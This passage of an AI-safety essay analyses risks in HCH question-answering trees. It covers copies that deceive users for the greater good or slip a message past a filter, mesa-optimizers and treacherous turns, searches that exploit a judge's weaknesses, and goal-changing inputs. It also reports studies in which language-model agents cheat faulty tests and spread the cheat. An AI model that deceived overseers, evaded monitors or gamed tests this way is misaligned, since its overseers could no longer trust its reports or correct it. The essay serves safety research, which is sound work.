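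The maximiser also complicates the idea that the tree has one goal. The root still wants to help the user, while the branch below is maximising a flawed description. Christiano has said that one can ask what a system of many agents is trying to do as long as the agents work together coherently, for example because they have settled on an efficient compromise between their aims. An incoherent system may be trying to do several things at once, and he prefers to ask whether such a system is benign. In the same discussion, another participant thought HCH might be one of the few coherent systems of many agents. A critic replied with a version of this example, and added that nodes further down might also work on conflicting subgoals.

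Christiano considered a well-meaning human who asks a powerful question-answering machine something that sets off harmful optimization. He counted the human and machine together as not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. On that view, whether a tree is safe depends partly on which questions its members will ask.

### What if the best answer isn't an answer?

The trees that passed the tests so far were planning something, so one might hope that HCH remains a tool if its users ask only questions of fact. A doctoral student in philosophy defended a similar view in an essay on HCH, though he warned that some questions might turn parts of the tree against its users. He argued that HCH, like a large, competent human organisation, would work honestly on the question, return an answer and stop, rather than push a goal as far as it will go. He also argued that if the person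 copied wouldn't try to manipulate us, the tree won't either.

A commenter replied that HCH is an agent because Hugh is one, and gave a deliberately contrived example. Hugh knows that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. The user asks, "What is the capital of France?" Hugh outputs "42", so HCH does too. HCH fails to do its task because it shares our values, and it would be strange to call it aligned if it answered "Paris" and let the world end.

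This case changes the result of the behaviour test for factual questions. We would predict "Paris" if we treated HCH as a question-answerer, but "42" if we considered Hugh's concern for the world. When the tree was multiplying, it looked like a calculator only because no copy of Hugh knew of a reason to do anything else.

The commenter thought that users would ordinarily ask the wrong question. If HCH cared about the outcome and could find a reply that would improve the world a thousand times as much as a correct answer to the user's question, it would send that reply. Including the correct answer as well might not be worthwhile if 100,000 other questions were more important. We could instead ask HCH which question to ask next, but then it would be choosing both the questions and the answers, and the commenter thought that the user, if anything, would be the tool.

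*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, by Joe Collman, develops this idea for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue for competing answers and a human picks the winner. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead offers a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues persuasively that the world will be better off if he wins. A judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob. The judge can use Bob's idea whoever wins, but choosing Bob trains the system to give more answers like his.

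Collman expects the change to be gradual, with debaters first clarifying the question, then adjusting it, extending it and finally ignoring it as they become more capable. He thinks this could begin soon after the system becomes better than its users at deciding what they should ask next. The judge could insist on the rules and request the valuable information later, but a strong debater can argue that more people will die with every delay. Choosing a judge who always follows rules isn't dependable either, because a skilled debater might talk the judge out of it.

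Collman was over 99 per cent confident that this problem arises when debaters play optimally before a human judge who decides by consequences. He was less sure about its practical effects, and found the matter less clear-cut for HCH, which has no debaters who gain by tempting a judge. In weak HCH, someone must also discover the valuable alternative before the root can send it. A Hugh who receives a question about France has no special reason to ask his copies how to save the world, and a copy further down who happens to find out has to get the message past several callers who expected something else. Collman makes a related point that when people judge a debate in small pieces, a judge who sees only the conclusion "break the rules", without the argument for it, will probably still follow the rules.

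These differences make the problem less likely in a small tree with narrow questions, but they don't remove it, because Hugh brings his own knowledge and values to every call. He may already know of something more important than the question he was asked, and a capable tree lets him work out what to do about it.

### A modest assistant

The essay's author answered that HCH doesn't have to solve every problem. It is meant to be a first research assistant that helps people design a better AI system later. He wrote that a meek assistant is enough for that job, meaning one that works on whatever question it gets, even if a wiser person would have asked a different one. He wasn't sure whether to call it a tool or an agent. A meek system can do harm if its users give it the wrong problem, but the more carefully designed system that follows could deal with unwise requests.

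The commenter agreed that such an assistant would be useful, but saw no argument that HCH would be one. HCH was supposed to be trustworthy because it imitates a human with good values. A meek version would have to depart from that human whenever he would set the task aside. Trusting it in those cases would require a new justification, and the commenter didn't know of one.

Checking the answers wouldn't change Hugh's motives. Suppose a filter rejects everything that isn't a reply to the user's question, so Hugh can't output "42". He still believes that the world depends on that number, so he will look for a permitted answer that conveys it, such as one mentioning that Paris has 42 of something. The filter only makes some ways of straying from the task less effective. The commenter compared this to confining an AI in a box, and found it more worrying the more capable the system becomes.

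Under the research-assistant plan, Hugh would also have the strongest reasons to depart from his task when the users most want him to stick to it. He has little reason to do so when answering routine questions. But if the users ask for the last piece of information they need to build a far more powerful AI, his answer could affect everyone's future, even if building it takes years.

None of this makes HCH malign. The Hugh who outputs "42" is doing what almost anyone would want, and people consult human experts every day although they are agents. An HCH that inherits human agency also inherits human values. But if a well-meaning tree might mislead its users for their own good, catching it in a deception no longer proves that something has gone wrong, and a harmful process inside it could claim the same motive.

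Making HCH more like a tool also has a downside. Suppose the developers train Hugh to consider only the exact question he receives. When a copy is asked "What behavior is best according to those values?", he will return the highest-scoring action. Without that training, Hugh might have objected that the description of the values looked incomplete. The restriction would remove the judgement that could have stopped the maximiser, which is part of the reason for putting a human in the tree.

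Corrigibility offers a middle course between these two outcomes, because it allows Hugh to depart from a task as long as he does so openly. He can refuse to answer, or write "Paris, but please read this first". The "42" case rules this out by stipulating that only one exact output saves the world, but real cases will rarely be so strict. Hugh would still have to be honest even when he believed that deception would do more good. Good values alone don't guarantee that, so the people who choose and instruct him would need another reason to expect it.

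## How could a search inside the tree produce something with its own aims?

In all these cases, the aims come from Hugh or the people who consult him, but a search inside the tree could bring in an aim that belongs to neither. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss the scheme of Christiano and colleagues in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. They treat the scheme as a way to make a small agent more capable while keeping its values, but think the agent would have to know how to break problems into easier pieces "without giving rise to malign subcomputations". With so many copies of itself to call on, the agent could easily try a brute-force search, going through a huge number of possible solutions and keeping whichever scores best.

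Brute-force search is tempting because it takes no insight. A Hugh who can't design a good bus timetable may still be able to recognise one, and he has enough copies to check a great many. The danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once we use it to choose things. The search that favoured a transit plan because it headed off objections was an example. That plan could do nothing until someone carried it out. But if the candidates are computer programs, some may run searches of their own, and the tree may end up giving work to a program with its own aim.

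### Stairs, houses and pizza

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why a system might contain parts that work against it: subgoals, pointers and search.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it, but a part that pursues a subgoal can do so without regard to its purpose. In one example, a house-building agent sets up a subsystem that cares only about stairs. The subsystem should care about stairs only as parts of houses, but if it has to understand everything about houses, the agent has created a second house-builder inside itself without simplifying the task. HCH has some protection here because a Hugh who designs stairs still cares about houses, though he may not know which house the stairs are for.

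Demski and Garrabrant use "pointers" to mean the stand-ins that parts of a system use because they can't hold the whole goal. The problem is how to ask a part to do X rather than to convince the rest of the system that it is doing X. They imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to track its success. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may do best by fooling the part that forms beliefs. In HCH, a caller sees only the reply, so he may be unable to tell a persuasive wrong answer from a correct one. An honest Hugh won't exploit this, but he might pass on the output of a program that does.

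That program could come from a search. Demski and Garrabrant think it may not be very hard to align parts that people design entirely, or subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. But a problem-solver eventually splits the problem as far as it knows how. It then has to search by trial and error, and nobody designs what that search finds.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the original search the base optimizer. If it finds a solution that is itself a search process with its own objective, that solution is a mesa-optimizer. The two objectives can easily differ. The mesa-optimizer's objective has to help with the original task on the examples that the base search checks, or the search would have discarded it. It also has to be easier to pursue than the original objective, because repeating the same search would save no work. It will therefore tend to be something like a good rule of thumb.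 For example, if the base search is looking for ways to get pizza, the mesa-optimizer's objective may be to knead dough.

Suppose Hugh's copies look for a dispatching program that would have kept waits short in last year's bus records. They might choose a program that searches for ways to keep few people standing at each stop, since empty stops and short waits went together in the records. Once the program controls real buses, it may find that a stop also empties when several buses in a row drive past it, because people give up and walk. The program still has the same objective, which the search selected because it did well on the records.

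Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses evolution as its main example of this process. Natural selection favored DNA that made more copies of itself, and in one case this produced brains that could plan. The goals of those brains matched reproduction well at first, but the match broke down after they began to share ideas and gained abilities very quickly. This is good evidence that a blind search can produce something with its own aims, but much weaker evidence about how soon this happens, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

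A sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer might also work out that someone is testing it. It could then do well on the tests in order to be kept and change its behaviour afterwards, which is called a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show why testing alone can't rule this out. Suppose we need a program that prints 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can watch the output but can't understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program of length L will never do this, we would have to watch it for at least the longest such delay among programs of that length. That delay is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

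This is a worst case, and most programs that have printed a million 1s will probably go on printing them. Hugh may also be able to read some of the code. But trial and error is most useful for problems he can't solve by reading and reasoning, so the programs it finds are likely to be the ones he understands least.

### Nobody has to know what the tree is running

A tree of people can run such a program without any of them understanding it. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger proves that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, using a tree in which each person needs to see only a small part of the computation. A person at one node is asked what a Turing machine is doing at step i. He asks three questions about step i − 1: what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, which symbol was to the left, and which was to the right. He then looks up the machine's rule and returns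 the new state and symbol. Other nodes trace the remaining symbols back in a similar way. The answers for step 0 are given.

Each node in this construction sees at most three squares of the tape. The questions mostly contain step numbers and positions, so the tree can follow a computation whose memory is far too large to fit in any message. This is extremely inefficient, though, because the questions multiply at every step back. Following 100 steps takes more than 10³⁰ calls if the copies don't share answers.

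If the machine's whole memory fits in a message, the tree can use a much more efficient method. A Hugh who has to run 1,000 steps asks one copy to run the first 100, passes the result to a second copy for the next 100, and continues through ten copies, each of whom divides up their share in the same way. A tree with ten branches per node and twelve levels below the root can run a trillion consecutive steps this way. If the program plays chess, the tree plays to win, even though the copies may not know that they are running a chess program.

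This is Yudkowsky's worry about good people operating a machine they don't understand, and the possibility is hard to rule out by design. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* discusses systems that unexpectedly turned out to be Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program. It argues that avoiding this is the hard part, because useful systems become Turing-complete unless someone actively prevents it. People who can follow written rules and pass notes can also run programs.

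Being able to run a program doesn't give the copies a reason to run it. A dangerous program has to enter the tree either from outside, in a question or a document, or through a search that the copies carry out themselves.

### Forty bits of selection

A tree of that size, with ten branches and twelve levels, could search by brute force. The root gives each of its ten copies a different digit. Each of them adds a second digit in all ten possible ways and passes the results down. After twelve levels, each of the trillion copies in the bottom row has a different twelve-digit number. Suppose each number picks out one candidate, such as a bus timetable that a computer generates from it. Each copy in the bottom row spends 15 minutes scoring his candidate, and each copy above passes up the best of the ten he receives. The tree can find the best-scoring timetable this way without any copy having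 an idea about how to design one. The bottom row alone does about 29 million years of work.

Halving the number of candidates takes one bit of selection. Going from 10¹² candidates to one takes

log₂(10¹²) ≈ 40 bits.

All 40 bits of selection go towards finding a candidate that the judge scores highly. Suppose first that the judge makes only ordinary errors, like those assumed earlier for the transit plans. The winner then looks about ten standard deviations better than a typical candidate but is actually about five better.

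Demski and Garrabrant call this mildest form of the problem regressional Goodhart. They expect other forms to appear as the search gets stronger. In causal Goodhart, we act on something that accompanies what we want but doesn't cause it, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches unusual candidates for which the score and the true value are no longer correlated. In adversarial Goodhart, a candidate actively manipulates the score. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any large and rich enough search space is bound to contain such candidates.

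Now suppose the judge has a weakness, and a fraction b of the candidates exploit it to get a higher score than any honest candidate could. One of them wins whenever the search includes at least one. With N candidates, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − b)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nb).

If one candidate in a billion exploits the weakness, about a thousand of the trillion will do so, and one of them is practically certain to win. If one in a trillion exploits it, the chance that such a candidate wins is 63 per cent. That chance falls to one per cent only if the rate is one in a hundred trillion.

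The judge's past record is weak evidence that he will judge the search's candidates reliably. If one candidate in a billion exploits his weakness, a Hugh who scored a thousand random candidates a day for 50 years would have less than a two per cent chance of meeting one. He would have good reason to think himself reliable, but the tree's search would still find a candidate that exploits his weakness the first time it ran.

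The danger depends on the candidates. If the twelve-digit numbers are themselves the programs, each program is only about five bytes long, which is probably too short for anything that schemes. The search is more dangerous if each number selects a variation on something already complex, such as a large neural network. It is also more dangerous if each round starts from the winners of the last, as in natural selection, because a search guided this way can reach complex candidates that random sampling would almost never find.

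### What could turn Hugh?

Hugh is the judge in HCH, so the tree is vulnerable to anything he would misjudge. The philosophy student who argued that HCH would do honest work and stop also worried about adversarial questions, meaning questions that make a copy of Hugh reconsider his goals so radically that he no longer answers in good faith. That copy might then slant his answers to manipulate the copies above him.

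One kind contains a persuasive ideological argument. Over the last century, books and manifestos, often using bad arguments, convinced many people to abandon their earlier goals and work for a cause. The student thought this danger was manageable because the developers can choose a level-headed Hugh, warn him about attempts to change his values, and have him work in the frame of mind he uses for research. Keeping questions short also helps, though the student wouldn't rule out that 280 characters could be enough to persuade somebody.

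He was more worried about proofs that carry threats. Suppose Hugh uses an automated theorem prover to check whether his assumptions have bad consequences. It returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, many simulated copies of him will live his life up to this moment and then be tortured forever. He looks for a mistake and can't find one. Being calm and intelligent wouldn't protect him, because the threat works on anyone who follows the reasoning.

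Nobody has yet encountered a convincing argument of this kind. The student concluded that such arguments must be rare among the ideas people have explored, but might well exist. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because a proof only shows what follows from its premises, and a theorem prover can't establish that anyone is able and willing to carry out the threat. Hugh would have to believe that already or get the belief from somewhere else.

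The broadest danger comes from unconstrained searches over computations, which can produce inputs that no person would think of. Human brains evolved without anyone checking them for security flaws. The student therefore found it plausible that some short texts, perhaps even strings that look like nonsense, would change a reader's goals, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure.

Such strings could exist without posing much danger. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to arrange 280 letters and spaces, and if a tree sampled a trillion of them at random, almost certainly all would be gibberish. The student compared the risk to being converted by a book. That is unlikely if you pick books at random in a library, and much more likely if someone who wants to convert you picks them. A guided search that keeps whatever affects Hugh most strongly is like the second case, although no person intends the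 effect.

### When the search covers every program

The Solomonoff prior is the extreme case, because it includes every possible program. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length and doesn't depend on how long the program runs. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a very short program can describe a simple universe, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The paper estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life, and a way to read off an output. The inhabitants of that universe could bias predictions elsewhere by first making its output predict accurately, so that it carried weight, and then distorting it when an important decision was at stake.

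Critics have objected that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign ought to be longer than one that stays honest, and so should have less weight. The reply is that the inhabitants come up with the change themselves, so nobody has to write it into the program. Another objection is that the inhabitants would need an enormous amount of computing power to simulate other people's decisions, and might prefer to use it for something else. The post answers that influence over many universes might justify using that much, but admits that how much they would need is an empirical question. The inhabitants of different universes might also want different things and so cancel out each other's influence. The post replies that a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any one decision.

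A finite tree has a protection that the prior lacks, because every step uses some of its limited computation. A blind search through all 16-byte programs would need a tree 39 levels deep, with ten branches at each node, and the tree would then have to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolved in it. No real system will do this by accident. The ideal HCH is defined without a limit on computation, so an argument that it is safe can't rely on this protection.

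### Refusing to search

The philosophy student proposed that the copies of Hugh follow a rule against unconstrained searches over computations. The student's reason was that people have been reasoning for thousands of years and have produced few texts that turn readers against their own goals. A tree that keeps to human ways of thinking should also produce few such texts, whereas no comparable record is known for automated searches in general.

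A critic objected that a hostile AI outside the tree could search for a message that seems innocent but leads some copy deep inside the tree to ask an adversarial question. The student answered that he was assuming no such adversary had access to HCH. This assumption is hard to maintain once the tree reads documents that other people have written.

Refusing to run such searches also makes the tree less capable. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the system directly, and that machine learning in general works this way. A tree that gave up all such methods would lose its trained networks and much of its optimization software, and would have to compete with systems that use them. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether we should solve problems by figuring things out instead of by massive search, but then ask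 how to do that when nobody knows how to solve the problem except by trying things.

A narrower rule would lose less. Arbital lists conditions under which a search should be safe, and one is that the candidates are too simple to contain an optimizer. This would allow a search through a trillion timetables, because a timetable can't plan, but forbid the same search through dispatching programs. The search can still find a timetable that exploits a weakness in the judge, so the rule keeps out mesa-optimizers without removing the 40 bits of pressure.

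It is also hard to say exactly what Hugh should refuse to do. A copy who thinks of ten options and picks the best is doing ordinary careful thinking, and he applies a little over three bits of selection. If the copies below him do the same for each option, and so on through twelve levels, the tree has again applied 40 bits, although each copy compared only ten options. This is safer than blind enumeration, because a person thought of each option and can give reasons for it, but the pressure on the judge is similar.

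The tree could search less hard instead of refusing to search. A quantilizer picks at random from among the best candidates rather than taking the very best. Suppose it picks from the top thousandth, which in the example is a billion candidates. If about a thousand of those exploit the judge's weakness, the chance of picking one is one in a million, which removes almost all of the danger. With the ordinary kind of error, the pick will really be about 2.4 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, compared with five for the best of the trillion, so the tree gives up about half the benefit.

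Demski and Garrabrant give a more general guarantee. Suppose we trust a source of candidates, meaning that its average error is below c. If we pick at random from the top fraction f, we overestimate the candidate's value by at most c/f on average. This limit is 1,000c for the top thousandth, but 10¹²c for the single best of a trillion, which is too high to be reassuring. They also point out that nobody has said where a trusted source would come from. Whoever chooses f will be tempted to make it smaller, because the results will seem to keep improving until the method fails, possibly without warning.

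### A judge bigger than the search

The tree could put far more work into checking candidates than into producing them, rather than leaving each judgment to one Hugh with 15 minutes. If a team of a million copies of Hugh reviewed each of the trillion candidates, that would take 10¹⁸ reviewers, a million times the size of the original search.

Two rounds would take far fewer calls. Single copies score all the candidates, and large teams review only a shortlist. But candidates that fool the single copies will get onto the shortlist first. If a thousand candidates do this and the shortlist has a thousand places, the large teams will see nothing else. They may reject every one, but then the search has produced nothing useful. With a shortlist of a million, the same thousand take up only 0.1% of the places. Reviewing each finalist with a million copies adds another trillion calls, which only about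 doubles the number needed for the search alone.

This looks worthwhile, provided the large teams don't share the quick judge's weakness. They should be much better at catching a hidden assumption or a clause that one person was too rushed to read, but they may be no better at resisting an argument that persuades every copy of Hugh. Choosing the best of a million finalists also puts another 20 bits of selection pressure on the large teams, so their weaknesses have to be very rare.

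As the philosophy student understood him, Christiano expects deliberate checks to overcome harmful patterns as trees grow. People design the checks for a purpose, so the checks should use computing power more efficiently than harmful patterns that arise by accident. The argument is plausible for dangers that do arise by accident. It is weaker for a search that selects candidates by their scores, because such a search is very efficient at finding whatever the judge rates highly, including candidates the judge rates highly by mistake.

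Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong argument that it always can. There is a partial argument for the two-round tree, since a million reviewers should be able to out-think one small program. But in a large enough search, a program may get past them by luck, without being clever. If the city installs it as the dispatching program, it may run for years with more data and computing power than it had during the review.

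Christiano doesn't consider this part of the problem solved. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he lists avoiding "optimization daemons in systems about as smart as you are" among the difficulties that remain for his approach.

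## Can ideas spread through the tree and come to serve themselves?

Selection among ideas can begin without any Hugh deciding to start it, unlike a search through candidate programs. A tree of a billion Hughs exchanges about two billion messages, and each Hugh chooses what to repeat from the messages he has read. Those choices can produce the memetic selection that worried Christiano.

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for ideas that spread by copying, much as genes do. *Cognition spaces* (2026) models a meme as a piece of information with a fitness, which is how readily it spreads, and a mutation rate, which is how often it turns into another meme. Selection needs variation, copying and unequal success. HCH has all three, but questions and answers spread through it in different ways.

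### Questions multiply on the way down

The Hughs are identical, but they write widely varied messages because they receive different questions. A Hugh who splits up a question often copies part of it into the subquestions. If his question includes a warning that the council distrusts trams, he may repeat the warning in several subquestions. Some messages are copied more than others, since an urgent warning will probably get into more subquestions than a dull one.

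As a simple illustration, suppose each node asks b subquestions, and a pattern in its own question enters each of them with probability p. The expected number of nodes carrying the pattern then grows by a factor of bp at each level. With b = 10 and p = 0.2, it doubles, so a pattern in the root's question has 1,024 carriers on average ten levels down. A version with p = 0.3 has about 59,000, or 58 times as many.

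A pattern tends to die out if p is below 1/b, which is 0.1 here. Even at p = 0.2, about one pattern in six dies out by chance, usually within the first few levels.

The number of carriers can grow while their share of the tree shrinks. The tenth level below the root has ten billion nodes, so 1,024 carriers there are about one in ten million. In a weak tree, each node receives input only from its caller, and nothing passes sideways between branches. A pattern can therefore keep its share from one level to the next only if Hugh repeats it in every subquestion, and repetition can never increase that share. This limit doesn't apply to an epidemic among people, or to a strong tree with a shared memory, where one entry can reach any node.

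The work itself also removes patterns. A Hugh who has to multiply 3 by 5019 has no reason to mention the council, and a line of questions ends as soon as someone answers without asking for help.

### Answers compete on the way up

Each caller asks ten questions and combines the replies into one answer, so a pattern from the bottom of this tree reaches the user only if ten callers in a row repeat it. If each caller repeats it with probability 0.9, it has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of reaching the user. If that probability is 0.5, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

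This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern has many chances to start in the bottom row. If one Hugh in a million there independently writes the same thing, it starts in 10,000 places. With a survival chance of 0.5 per level, we should expect about ten of those copies to reach the root. That average is a little misleading, because the surviving copies all meet the same few callers near the root and will tend to get past them together or not at all.

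Callers can't repeat everything in ten replies, so they also have to choose what to pass on. If each caller passed on only the most gripping reply, the tree would apply log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits of selection for gripping replies, compared with 40 bits in the deliberate search through a trillion timetables. Real Hughs would try to pass on what is correct and useful, so most of the selection should favour good answers. The rest would favour answers that wrongly seem true or important to Hugh. Nobody knows how large that part would be.

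Patterns also have little time to develop, since a message in this tree passes through only ten levels. An elaborate self-spreading message is therefore more likely to appear fully formed in one of the billions of answers than to develop step by step.

### Patterns that repair themselves

In the model, Hugh either repeats a pattern or drops it, but people usually reword what they pass on, so a lasting pattern has to survive rewording. An essay on whether HCH would give good answers, even with perfect copies of a person, describes such patterns as attractors. An attractor is a set of messages, small compared with all possible messages, such that a person who reads one message in the set will write another in the set. The term comes from dynamical systems, where a standard example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.

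The essay's example of an attractor is very sad text. If a very sad question leads Hugh to write a very sad subquestion, the copy who reads it will do the same. Attractors can also be good, because careful answers may encourage more careful answers. Some attractors would produce endless chains of questions. A Hugh who receives a question about malaria vaccines might ask a copy about antimalarial drugs, and that copy might ask another about vaccines. HCH needs safeguards against endless loops anyway, but they wouldn't stop the sad text from spreading, since a chain of questions can end normally even if every question in it is sad.

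The definition strictly fits only the first subquestion each Hugh asks, because at that point he has read only his own question. His answer also depends on all the replies he gets, and almost certainly no small set of replies would force him to write another member of the set regardless of his question. The essay therefore uses a looser idea for answers, the probable attractor, which is a set of messages where a Hugh who reads one will write another with high probability. If that probability is 0.9 at each level, the attractor lasts about ten levels on average.

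A perfect hypnotic message is a poor attractor because small changes destroy it. Suppose a text of 280 characters works only if every character is right, and each character has a 99.9 per cent chance of being copied correctly each time. The text has a 76 per cent chance of surviving one copying and a 6 per cent chance of surviving ten. A mood of urgency doesn't depend on exact wording. If one Hugh tones it down, the next may still read it as urgent and turn it up again. According to the essay, the largest attractors are therefore likely to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour.

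This argument convinced the philosophy student that short texts that act on a reader like flashing lights, which had worried him, matter less as long as nothing in the tree searches for them. The tree can reach attractors without searching, because people's habits keep leading back to them. Attractors are also easier to remove, since changing Hugh's instructions or working conditions may be enough.

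In strong HCH, a message that depends on its exact wording could last if Hughs kept passing on a pointer to it, because the text behind a pointer stays the same at every level. This weakens the case that such messages wouldn't last.

### One person, a billion times

HCH is a psychological monoculture, comparable to a wheat crop of a single variety, which one disease could destroy. According to the essay, this is likely to make attractors larger, longer-lived and stranger.

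Suppose three people in ten would always repeat a certain alarming message and the rest never would. If every node in a tree is a copy of one person chosen at random, the message has a 30 per cent chance of getting from a given bottom node up through ten callers. If each caller is instead a different person chosen at random, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. People in the two trees are equally gullible on average, but in the first tree they are all gullible about the same things.

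The tree also copies Hugh's frame of mind. If he starts with an unproductive approach to a philosophical question, so does every new copy, and that approach will shape how he interprets their replies. He might notice the problem and ask his copies for arguments that could change his mind. The essay's author thought Hugh would then mostly receive attractors, and concluded that HCH's answers to such questions would depend heavily on luck.

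One commenter replied that if we can find a solution to a problem, a sufficiently reliable and extended imitation of us will find it too. The commenter added that if the imitated researchers are bound to end up in some strange attractor, so is our own research. The author agreed that a person's ordinary life can be seen as a process with attractors, but named three differences. HCH is a monoculture, its messages carry far less information than a person carries from one day to the next, and its members are expected to produce "an answer", while the state of mind a person carries into the next day doesn't have to be one.

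The commenter doubted that the last difference was a real constraint, because the people in the tree decide what counts as an answer. The user could ask for the most useful thoughts Hugh can have in a million rounds of work, and each Hugh could pass his notes to the next. Learning from notes takes longer than remembering, but longer rounds would allow for that. The commenter also thought the monoculture was avoidable. A tree could imitate a community of researchers who post on a forum, though it shouldn't imitate the whole world, because that could include a malign AI.

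This is a good answer to the claim that HCH must do worse than ordinary research. It is less reassuring about HCH's safety, because human communities do get stuck, and the tree lacks their ability to check ideas against evidence. Someone can end a false rumour about bus ridership by going out and counting passengers, but a Hugh can only ask another Hugh. A commenter in a separate discussion suspected that this lack of regular contact with evidence makes HCH especially vulnerable to memetic selection, and asked whether giving the Hughs a laboratory would help.

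### Do the lessons of institutions carry over?

In that discussion, an alignment researcher who doubts that people are good at splitting up hard problems argued that HCH would inherit the selection effects of human institutions. These effects don't depend on what the members intend. If a firm's staff copy the reports that impress managers, the reports will become more impressive over the years, even if nobody tries to mislead anyone.

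A sceptic asked why this should apply to HCH. Unlike people in real institutions, copies of Hugh share the same interests, and an ideal tree can add any number of coordinators without paying for their time. The sceptic said that standard economic theories attribute the inefficiencies of firms and markets to conflicts of interest, and that most of those inefficiencies would vanish if everyone wanted the same thing. The sceptic asked for more detail and an example.

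The researcher imagined a Hugh deep in the tree who ignores his task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for it. If the argument is compelling, his caller passes it on, and so does the caller above. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and people who receive several will choose which to repeat. Even if everyone does their best, the message that reaches the user may have been selected from an enormous number of competing candidates.

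This example is hard to dismiss, because a Hugh who had discovered a real emergency, like the one who answers "42", would also set his task aside. A caller who ignored every off-topic warning would sometimes ignore a true one, so a good tree has reason to let such warnings through, and selection can act on them. But the example shows only that the process is possible, not how often Hughs would write such messages or how often careful callers would fall for them.

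Ideas can also spread without a dramatic message. The researcher pointed out that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, which makes those answers more persuasive and helps them spread up the tree. This seems more likely to matter in practice, because it could affect ordinary questions at every level.

The researcher had worked at startups of about 20 people and said they had coordination problems even though most of the people there weren't seeking credit. This is some evidence that goodwill isn't enough for a group to work well, but it is weak evidence about selection among messages, which is a different problem. The sceptic still wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

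### Errors, habits and plans

People who worry about memes in HCH may mean an error, a habit or a plan, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

An error that spreads can be as simple as a ridership figure with an extra zero. Hughs repeat it because they trust whoever gave it to them, and it stops mattering once everyone who used it has the right figure. A pattern that persists, such as treating every question as an emergency, comes back after a correction because the Hughs keep recreating it. A process that plans would respond to the same correction by changing its approach, for example by writing calm messages if callers began to reject urgent ones.

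A pattern can serve itself without planning, as a flu virus does. The virus has features that help it spread because versions without them died out, and messages that survive selection in the tree would have such features for the same reason. Christiano feared that patterns might eventually become powerful consequentialists. That requires much more than spreading, and ten levels of copying seem far too few to build a planner from nothing.

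But the copies of Hugh in the tree can already plan. If Hugh becomes convinced that everyone must hear an idea, he will use his own intelligence to spread it, and he will look for another way when a caller objects. People spread ideologies like this too. This is the most plausible way for an idea in the tree to gain the abilities of an agent, since Hugh supplies them.

### A cheat that spreads

Nobody can test these claims on HCH itself, but researchers can plant an idea in a group of language models and track how it spreads. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. They tried this in six common systems for running teams of models. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and including a reviewer didn't reliably prevent this.

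In two of the systems, a manager passes work to several workers, a little like a shallow HCH tree. An error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of the agents in one system and 15.9 per cent in the other. This fits the difference between questions, which carry a mistake down to everyone below, and answers, which a caller must accept before they spread further. The high figures may overstate how easily a casual remark would spread, since Xie and colleagues put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to follow. A subtler influence can spread less completely. In *Thought Virus*, a hidden bias in one of six agents weakened as it passed through the network but did not vanish.

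*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the largest study of this kind, examines cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

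Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

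From the second round on, agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheating agent had written its own code, so the idea had spread without the exact code.

In one experiment, agents learned from cheats even when an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one shows them how to pass a test that honest work fails. A caller in HCH could likewise correctly judge an answer to be bad and still learn from it.

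Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, growing by a factor of about 1.4 per round. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Some of the rise probably had another cause. In a separate experiment, agents that had watched six honest teammates fail cheated 14 per cent of the time, even though they had not seen anyone cheat.

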